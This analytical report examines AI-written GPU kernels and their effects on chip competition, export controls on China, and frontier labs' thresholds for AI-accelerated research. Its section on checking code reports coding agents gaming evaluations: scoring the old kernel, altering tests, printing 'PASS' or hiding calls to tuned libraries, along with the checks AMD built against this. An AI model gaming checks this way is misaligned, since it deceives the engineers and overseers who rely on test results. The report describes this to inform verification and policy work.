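The case still matters because d-Matrix's Corsair chip has its own instruction set and no established library of models. The agent therefore had little existing code to adapt, whereas an agent on an AMD GPU has a great deal. If Infinity can repeat the result on other chips, a new chipmaker would no longer need years of software work before customers could run their first model.

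In internal documents, Amazon described CUDA as a major barrier to the adoption of its Trainium and Inferentia chips, according to a Business Insider report retold in 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). Amazon's cloud customers have to move their own code to these chips, and many have no kernel engineers.

Google avoids most of this problem because it is the largest user of its own TPUs. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini's training improved a kernel that never depended on CUDA, so it provides little evidence about how easily an outside customer could move to TPUs.

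### Why Nvidia may keep much of its lead

Nvidia uses coding agents too. Ankit Patel, who runs its developer programs, says the agents speed up CUDA's development and let the company test it on a larger scale. He also expects the shift toward inference and agents to increase demand for software and hardware that one company has tuned together.

The same agents should still help Nvidia's rivals more, at least with kernels. Suppose Nvidia's kernels reach 75% of their chip's peak and a rival's reach 40%. If agents raise both to 80%, Nvidia's kernels become 7% faster and the rival's become twice as fast. Earlier results fit this pattern. Nvidia's agent gained at most 3.5% over cuDNN on ordinary attention, while Meta's KernelEvolve made its largest gains on Meta's own chip.

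Nvidia can stay ahead by shifting the competition to new areas. Shan and colleagues argue that it has already done so, and that serving a model across many servers now matters more than speed on a single server. AMD has made most of the techniques this requires work individually, but some combinations still fail on particular models or networks. Bing Xu, who sold his previous company to Nvidia and worked there until April 2026, says the outcome depends on whether rivals catch up faster than Nvidia moves into new areas.

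#### Checking the code

Xu thinks the biggest bottleneck is checking code, because agents can write it much faster than anyone can verify it. He expects CUDA's testing tools, the most extensive available, to become Nvidia's next advantage.

AMD's experience supports the first part of this argument. *GEAK V3* describes the latest version of AMD's agent GEAK, which can write kernels in three programming languages. The developers had to fix a fault that made GEAK score the old kernel instead of the new one. They also added a setting that removes any changes the agent makes to the tests. Another AMD tool looks for code that just prints "PASS" and for kernels that contain a hidden call to one of AMD's tuned libraries. With such checks in place, a rewritten 8-bit layer made one model run about 22% faster on the MI355X. Mixture-of-experts kernels gained only about 10%.

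A faulty kernel can also produce answers that look normal. In one configuration on AMD chips, DeepSeek R1 wrote fluent text but got every problem wrong on a school mathematics test. Shan and colleagues trace this to a kernel that read memory before anything had been stored there, though they don't say whether a person or an AI model wrote it. After AMD fixed that fault, the model still scored about 80% when it handled 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at other loads, so a test at any other load would have missed the remaining fault.

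#### What the models have learned

Models' training data contains far more CUDA code than code for rival chips. Chris Lattner, Modular's chief executive, says chip software is a small field with few public examples to learn from, and calls the excitement about agents "very overblown". He thinks writing code is a small part of the job and tuning it for production is harder. Modular sells software that runs on many chips, so Lattner would benefit if customers left CUDA, but not if agents made his product unnecessary.

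This handicap seems possible to overcome. Models wrote good kernels in Ave's unfamiliar language after reading a short reference, and Infinity's agent managed to use an unfamiliar instruction set. AMD also publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, so agents can read it. Shan and colleagues think this gives AMD an advantage over Nvidia in work with agents.

#### Customers who could already leave

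The largest buyers already depended less on CUDA. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have spent years writing software for their own chips. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Meta uses several kinds of chips to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier, although its long history of Nvidia-specific development has made this harder.

Such companies could already pay engineers to write kernels for a new chip, so agents save them time. Agents give a small company an option it didn't have before, but it is less able to check the code they write. It will probably keep using open serving systems such as vLLM, so it can switch chips only when those systems run reliably on the new ones.

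### How a wider choice of chips adds computing power

Better kernels can make a chip worth buying that wasn't before. For a buyer with a fixed budget, what a rival chip offers depends on its price and on how well the software uses it:

output per dollar compared with Nvidia = peak speed per dollar compared with Nvidia × utilization compared with Nvidia

Suppose a rival chip has 1.3 times the peak speed per dollar.

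| Rival chip's utilization compared with Nvidia's | Output per dollar compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78x |
| 77% | 1.00x |
| 90% | 1.17x |
| 100% | 1.30x |

If new kernels raise the rival chip's relative utilization from 60% to 90%, the chip does 1.5 times as much work as before. But the buyer would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips, so it gets only 17% more computing power for the money it spends on the rival's. If that is a quarter of its budget, its total computing power rises by about 4%.

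The gain is larger when Nvidia's chips are sold out. A rival chip then adds computing power even at 60% relative utilization, and better kernels increase its contribution by the full 50%. Fast porting also lets a company use the chips sooner. Anthropic could test AMD's hardware in a weekend before committing to a large order, so it didn't have to rely on AMD's benchmarks.

The orders are large. Fierce Network reports a reference design that uses 246 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, 2 gigawatts could power at most about 8,100 Helios racks with 585,000 GPUs. Deliveries for the first gigawatt are due to start in the first half of 2027. OpenAI and Meta each have agreements with AMD for 6 gigawatts.

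Kernels are only one reason for these orders. AMD claims that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Rubin rack. It has also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta can receive AMD shares that, by Shan and colleagues' estimate, could be worth about 105% of what they pay for the racks. They receive the full amount only if they buy enough hardware and AMD's share price reaches $600. A customer might accept worse software in return for incentives this large.

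A credible threat to switch can also lower the price of Nvidia's chips, even for buyers who stay. Anthropic has about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A 5% discount on purchases of that size would save $40 billion, far more than the wages of the engineers whom Claude replaced for a few months.

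Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers. If it divides additional chips the same way, most will go to research and training.

The effect is smaller for the world as a whole. A GPU that Anthropic buys from AMD can't go to another company, so total computing power rises only if factories make more chips or the new owner uses them better. TSMC makes AMD's newest processors and Nvidia's with different production processes, so demand for both could raise total output. But memory is scarce for everyone, and Shan and colleagues think tight supply is why AMD dropped plans for up to a terabyte of extra memory per GPU.

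Faster porting could also help new kinds of chips reach the market. Anthropic is using Claude to help design its own AI chip, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. Like Corsair, the chip would start with almost no software, and Anthropic would need a full set of new kernels before using it to train or serve a model.

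## What do AI-written kernels mean for export controls on chips?

AI-written kernels weaken US export controls because they help Chinese companies switch to domestic chips and get more work out of them. But better kernels can't make up for a shortage of chips. If a Chinese chip has a third of a rival's peak speed, better software might raise its output from 19% to 33% of the rival's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

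### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since January, it decides case by case on sales to China of chips below two limits:

- a total processing performance of 21,000
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second

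Total processing performance is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, scores about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 and qualifies. The B200 scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so BIS will normally refuse a license to export it.

The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay orders from US customers, and that shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of its US shipments. An independent US laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. The US government takes a 25% fee on the sales, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

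In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to sell to Chinese companies' sites in any other country. BIS normally refuses these licenses.

Chinese companies could still rent US chips from foreign data centers, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, restricts this too. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule's stated aim is to keep these companies from training advanced models on US chips. Online retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt.

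The November rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule leaves chip factories fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chips fall outside the controls.

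The limits on sales to China are based on the number of chips or their peak specifications, so better kernels don't affect a chip's legal status. An H200 at 80% utilization does as much arithmetic as a B200 at 35%, but only the H200 qualifies for case-by-case review. The cap on shipments is based on the number of chips. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the US, it could sell up to 500,000 in China, and kernels that made those chips 25% more productive would add the equivalent of 125,000 chips without counting toward the cap.

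### The cost of switching to domestic chips

Export controls leave Chinese developers with fewer and weaker chips. Developers who turn to domestic chips must also move their software away from CUDA. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, CANN, came out in 2018 and is far less mature. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

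AI-written kernels mainly reduce this switching cost. An Ascend chip needs its own kernels because its processors differ from a GPU's. The Ascend 950PR tested in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) had 28 cores for matrix multiplication and 56 vector cores for other arithmetic, and an attention kernel has to divide its work between the two types. The number of blocks also affects speed. In one memory test, the measured delay rose from 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks to 391 with 64, probably because the last eight blocks had to wait for a free vector core. An automated search can find such thresholds by trying many settings.

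Agents' results on d-Matrix's and Meta's chips suggest that an unfamiliar instruction set wouldn't stop a model from writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, but the results don't show how fast those kernels would be.

### DeepSeek's work with Huawei

In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the protection Nvidia gets from its CUDA software was eroding fast, partly because AI can write code and so makes it much easier to build rival software. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) published extracts from the record. 凤凰网科技 reports that Liang also credited TileLang, a programming language for kernels.

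According to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said Huawei could end the dependence on Nvidia within a year. The leaked record of his remarks seems to be genuine, since *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. But Liang was speaking to investors, who had reason to welcome good news about Huawei.

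Liang was much less optimistic about computing power. He told the investors that DeepSeek would train larger models if it had the chips, and that the shortage gives its researchers fewer chances to run experiments. He attributed the talent gap between China and the US to this lack of practice. Kernel gains are especially valuable to a company this short of chips.

With TileLang, a person or model writes less chip-specific code. In CUDA, a programmer who wants top speed decides how to arrange the threads and when to move data between memories. In TileLang, the programmer describes the computation, how to divide the data into tiles and how the tiles relate. A compiler then produces code for the chip. 凤凰网科技 lists versions of TileLang for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Ascend chips.

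On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and five of its software libraries, which handle tasks such as matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. It is unclear how much of this code AI models wrote, but the code gives future models working examples to learn from, like the reference kernels that helped agents in Yang and colleagues' tests.

DeepSeek followed this on December 1 with DeepInfer, the system it uses to serve its own customers. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepInfer already runs the company's V4.1-Flash model for large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek says each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip would earn back its estimated $20,000 price in about seven weeks of continuous use, before electricity and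 other costs. Chu, who writes for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, doesn't compare the Ascend chips with Nvidia's.

The release could help other Chinese companies more than DeepSeek itself. Liang told investors that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would pay several times as much as DeepSeek to serve its models, because they lack its optimizations. If he is right, better software could save them more computing power than they would gain from several years of improvement in domestic chips.

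Training on Huawei's chips is less advanced. DeepSeek said it had optimized its V4 model for Ascend, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei got early access to the model while Nvidia and AMD did not. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training but did not specify the stage. Cunningham finds that the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips Liang mentioned could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its reinforcement learning. The evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek used them for V4's pretraining. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

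Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it has already trained a large model entirely on domestic chips. Its LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 50,000 accelerators. Cunningham considers this technically feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The model performs below the leading systems, and Meituan hasn't disclosed its chip utilization.

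### How much of the gap software can close

To separate the effect of software from that of hardware, suppose a domestic chip has a third of a rival's peak speed and runs at 25% utilization, while the rival runs at 45%. AI models then write better kernels, which raise the domestic chip's utilization to 45% as well.

| | Peak speed | Utilization | Output | Share of rival's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
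| Rival chip | 100 | 45% | 45 | 100% |
| Domestic chip before | 33.3 | 25% | 8.3 | 19% |
| Domestic chip after | 33.3 | 45% | 15 | 33% |

With AI-written kernels, the domestic chip does 1.8 times as much work as before, so a developer needs three of them to replace one rival chip instead of 5.4. Software can't close the rest of the gap, because the domestic chip would need 135% utilization to match the rival. Developers who use the rival chip can also improve their kernels with AI. If that raised the rival chip's utilization to 50%, the domestic chip would do 30% as much work as the rival, down from a third.

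Estimates for real chips are broadly similar. Cunningham compared Nvidia's GB300 with the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip for work that needs fast memory.

| Measure | GB300's advantage |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2x |
| Inference throughput | 2.9–3.3x |
| Peak arithmetic speed | About 5x |
| Training throughput | 8–10x |

The gap between Nvidia's GB300 and Huawei's Ascend is 1.6 to 2 times as large in training as in peak speed. The difference comes from Ascend's lower utilization, communication delays and failures, all of which better software can reduce. Even if Huawei eliminated this difference, the GB300 would still train models five times as fast. Inference depends more on memory, where the chips are closer, so a Chinese developer loses less by using Ascend to serve customers than to train models.

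There may be less room for improvement than in the example. Huawei reported about 30% utilization for a tuned training run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, higher than the 21% that Beam reached on Nvidia's GB300. The two runs used different models, so the figures don't show that Huawei's software is better. A slower chip is also easier to use fully. By Epoch AI's figures, to reach peak speed, Huawei's 950DT has to do 500 operations at 4-bit precision for every byte it loads, while Nvidia's B300 has to do about 1,700.

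Even so, higher utilization would save a lot of time. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a pretraining run the size of Kimi K3's, compared with about five days for 50,000 GB300s. If kernels and other software made the Ascend chips 1.5 times as productive, the run would take about 33 days. The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, so the larger benefit would be that developers could run more experiments beforehand.

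### Manufacturing, memory and connections

The gap is much wider for total output than for single chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with as much peak computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output would equal 23 million H100s. If Huawei's chips ran at 25% utilization and Nvidia's at 45%, Huawei's would do 2.1% as much work as Nvidia's. Raising Huawei's utilization to 45% would increase this to 3.8%, and raising it to 100% would increase it to 8.5%.

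For China, though, a 1.8x gain in productivity would be substantial. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, and its unit output is growing about 1.9x a year. At that rate, a 1.8x gain would equal 11 months of growth in Huawei's output. It would equal only about four months of growth in frontier training compute, which is growing 5x a year.

The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside a chip's processor. In 2025, Huawei relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The 950PR avoids this limit by using slower memory, which suits it to processing prompts.

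AI-written software could ease this shortage slightly by using memory more efficiently. But the same techniques would help Nvidia's customers, and better kernels can't increase the number of memory stacks a factory produces. Export controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist through 2030.

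Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by linking many of them, and plans a system with 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. All 72 Nvidia GPUs can exchange data at full speed at once. In Huawei's system, messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested, so the software has to keep most traffic between neighboring chips. AI models might help design this software, but testing it would require large clusters.

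### Competing conclusions for policy

If AI makes it easy to switch chips, the controls become somewhat less effective. Cunningham concludes that they still slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how those developers design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them. This fits the evidence from DeepSeek's inference and Meituan's training run. Removing the controls would still matter, because access to many more GB300s would cut training times severalfold.

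Easier switching between chips would weaken the US government's case for selling some chips as well as the case for controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that allowing H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS. A common version of this argument is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for CUDA and remain dependent on it. But if AI models can move that software in days, a company could use H200s now and switch to Ascend once Huawei makes enough chips.

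Others conclude that limits on hardware should stay. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei is falling further behind because of controls it hasn't been able to overcome. On this view, the growing ease of replacing software matters less because the number and quality of chips are the limiting factor. Controls on memory and chipmaking tools would then matter most. Better kernels even make enforcement more important. In the example above, each additional domestic chip does 1.8 times as much work after tuning, so a smuggled batch of memory is worth 1.8 times as much to its buyer.

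But smuggling would have to grow enormously to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Governments could also try to restrict access to the strongest coding models, since these are used to port software. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule included limits on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the US never enforced it, and BIS formally rescinded it in November. Such limits could delay Chinese companies if the best models are far better than others at writing kernels, as GPT-6 Astra was in Li and colleagues' test.

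Open-weight models, which anyone can download, greatly weaken this approach. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to expert speed on an AMD chip using the Ave system. DeepSeek mainly wants its next model to speed up its own development, according to 界面新闻.

Kernels are also easy to copy. Once one company publishes good Ascend kernels, as DeepSeek did in September, every other company with the same chips can use them. To be effective, a restriction on coding models would therefore have to prevent nearly every attempt to write such kernels.

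## How do safety policies and laws treat efficiency gains made by AI?

Safety policies cover efficiency gains made by AI only if the gains help speed up AI progress as a whole, and laws based on the number of training operations mostly don't account for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI-accelerated research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expects rather than on what its current models have done. The EU and California count the operations used to train a model. A faster kernel makes those operations cheaper to run without changing their number. A better algorithm can reduce the number enough to keep a capable model below the legal limit.

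### Thresholds for faster research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2. The company can meet the threshold for automated research in two ways. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

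1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much to research.
2. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9x. At double the rate, it would grow 81x. If AI-written kernels added 25% to the normal year, progress would be only about 10% faster:

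ln(9 × 1.25) / ln 9 ≈ 1.10

Better kernels alone would double the rate only if they made the chips nine times as productive within a year. Beam's chips reached 21% of their peak in steady running, so even at 80% they would be only 3.8 times as productive.

The second condition is hard to apply to kernels. If Claude writes a kernel that lets the same chips do 25% more training, the result is both more computing power and automated engineering. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify which of the two the gain would count as.

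OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have similar thresholds. The table uses their versions of April and September 2025.

| Company | Threshold for acceleration | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the normal rate of progress | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
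| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. OpenAI also has a lower level for models that help each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind gives no number for its threshold, so it could decide that the same doubling meets the threshold or that it doesn't.

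### Why kernel tests no longer rule out the risk

Kernel tasks were useful early tests for these thresholds because Anthropic could compare a model's speedup with the hours a person would need to match it. A low score was good evidence of low risk, since a model that couldn't match a day of an engineer's work on a well-defined kernel was very unlikely to replace a research team.

A high score on a kernel optimization test is much weaker evidence of high risk than a low score is of low risk. Claude Mythos Preview passed the speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work, yet Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold. Once every new model passes, the test can't distinguish a model that is good at optimizing kernels from one that could run a research program. Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached this point by August 2026, according to a commentary,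 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. One of these was a staff survey, but METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the models at the time was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests.

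Outside testers also depend heavily on the company whose model they test. To check Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee, and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

The speedrun can still show that a new model is better than the last one. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, partly because of its strong speedrun result. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

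### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Anthropic's position changed within nine months:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 doesn't cross the earlier threshold |
| April | Mythos Preview doesn't cross the new one, but confidence is lower than for any previous model |
| June | No sustained doubling caused by AI |
| August | AI makes research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two |
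| Early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet it, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | The company has met it, based on expected progress |

In April, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold refers to twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. Staff had estimated a month earlier that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, so Anthropic might already have met a threshold based on productivity.

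Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the earlier trend predicted, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was about as far above that trend as Mythos Preview had been. It took this as evidence against compounding acceleration, because compounding should have widened the gap.

The August risk report is the most disputed step. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of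 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR's own later estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, so the difference between 1.97x and 2x is tiny compared with the uncertainty. No measurement available today could determine whether Anthropic was above or below 2x in July.

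Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the statements of November 9 and 10 can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The first is about a single model, and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Cotra had already argued on November 6 that METR's findings put Anthropic past the threshold.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Instead, Anthropic plans to:

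- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems
- complete ambitious research projects on security, which it had started by April
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- make its internal teams better than outside bug hunters at breaking its safeguards
- publish risk reports on this work, with outside review

Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. Since Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold, it is unclear whether the review requirement applies yet. Under the policy's timetable, the next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

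### Limits on helping rivals

Anthropic also tries to prevent customers from using Claude to speed up rival developers. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that detect requests about frontier AI development. Anthropic's examples of such requests include work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and AI chip design. The company worries that other developers will build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards.

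Anthropic soon changed how these safeguards work. According to the system card's changelog for June 11, the first version differed in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards and had raised concerns about the model's welfare. In the revised version, a request that triggers the classifier goes to the latest Opus model instead, and the app tells the user. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on automatic model switching. Testers can therefore tell when they are no longer measuring Fable 5.

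Kernel writing is not among the listed examples, and it would be hard to block without affecting other users because the same matrix multiplication kernel can run a small biology model or a frontier language model. The safeguards also apply only to customers, so they don't slow the feedback loop inside Anthropic, and if they work, they widen its lead.

### Laws that count operations

Under the EU AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

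California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which is relevant here because the feedback loop runs mostly inside companies.

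Beam's pretraining, for example, ran on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days at an average of about 14% of peak speed, counting restarts and other lost time. It took roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's limit. At 40% of peak, the same chips would have performed about 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations in that time and exceeded the limit. Reaching California's limit on that cluster would take about 600 days at 14% and 209 days at 40%. Better kernels therefore let more developers reach the limits, but they don't change the legal status of a developer that uses them to train the same model sooner.

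A
 limit based on training cost can stop applying to a model when faster kernels make the same training run cheaper. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A 1.25x speedup would have cut the cost of a $110 million run to $88 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model, even though the model itself was identical.

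Better algorithms are a larger problem for laws based on operation counts. A model might need 10²⁶ operations to train today. If algorithms improve 2.8x a year, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a developer could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁵ after about 2.2 years. At Epoch AI's more recent best guess of 10x a year, this would take one year. An AI system that finds better training methods would shorten the time further.

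Both laws also leave out the computing power a model uses after release. When a model costs less to run, it can reason for longer on each problem, so a model just below the limit can become more capable in practice without crossing it.

Lawmakers partly anticipated efficiency gains. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk, and the EU AI Act requires it to update that threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions in the state's law, but the legislature would have to make any change.

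The laws also rely on companies' own safety frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for SB 53, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. In California, the number of operations used to train a model helps determine which developers the law covers, but each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A threshold for AI-accelerated research could therefore become binding if a developer includes it in the framework it publishes under the law.

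### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders could follow the feedback loop much better with five sets of figures:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Average utilization for each type of chip and workload | Whether software is getting more out of the same hardware |
| Serving cost for a fixed model, chip and response speed | Savings from software, without those from new chips or smaller models |
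| Share of the gains that came from AI-written changes, and how often people intervened | How much of the work AI did |
| Results when successive models tune the same system on the same budget | Whether better models find larger gains |
| Share of the saved computing power that goes to research, training and customers | How much of the gain reaches the next model |

Knowing the utilization would also help regulators check compliance. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate training operations from the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the average utilization, so an outsider needs all four figures to check the estimate.

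The share of an efficiency gain that came from AI is the hardest to measure. A developer could estimate it by having engineers tune a random sample of kernels without AI and comparing the results and the time taken.

Companies publish few of these figures. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, it cited the concern that details "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to withhold code and detailed methods, but a weaker reason to withhold averages, because a rival can't learn from an average how to achieve it. An average can still help somewhat, since a rival that sees a large gain is possible knows it is worth looking for.

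Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and Anthropic's policy allows it to redact trade secrets as well as dangerous information. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about the risks of AI comes from the companies themselves.

A developer could reveal less by publishing an index of its utilization instead of the actual levels. If it set utilization in the first quarter of 2026 at 100, a later value of 125 would show a 1.25x gain without revealing whether utilization had risen from 20% to 25% or from 40% to 50%. Independent reviewers could check the index against the private data. Anthropic's policy already calls for giving outside reviewers an almost complete risk report and letting them comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified. Reviewers could also publish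 estimates as ranges, such as AI-written kernels causing 5% to 15% of a year's acceleration.
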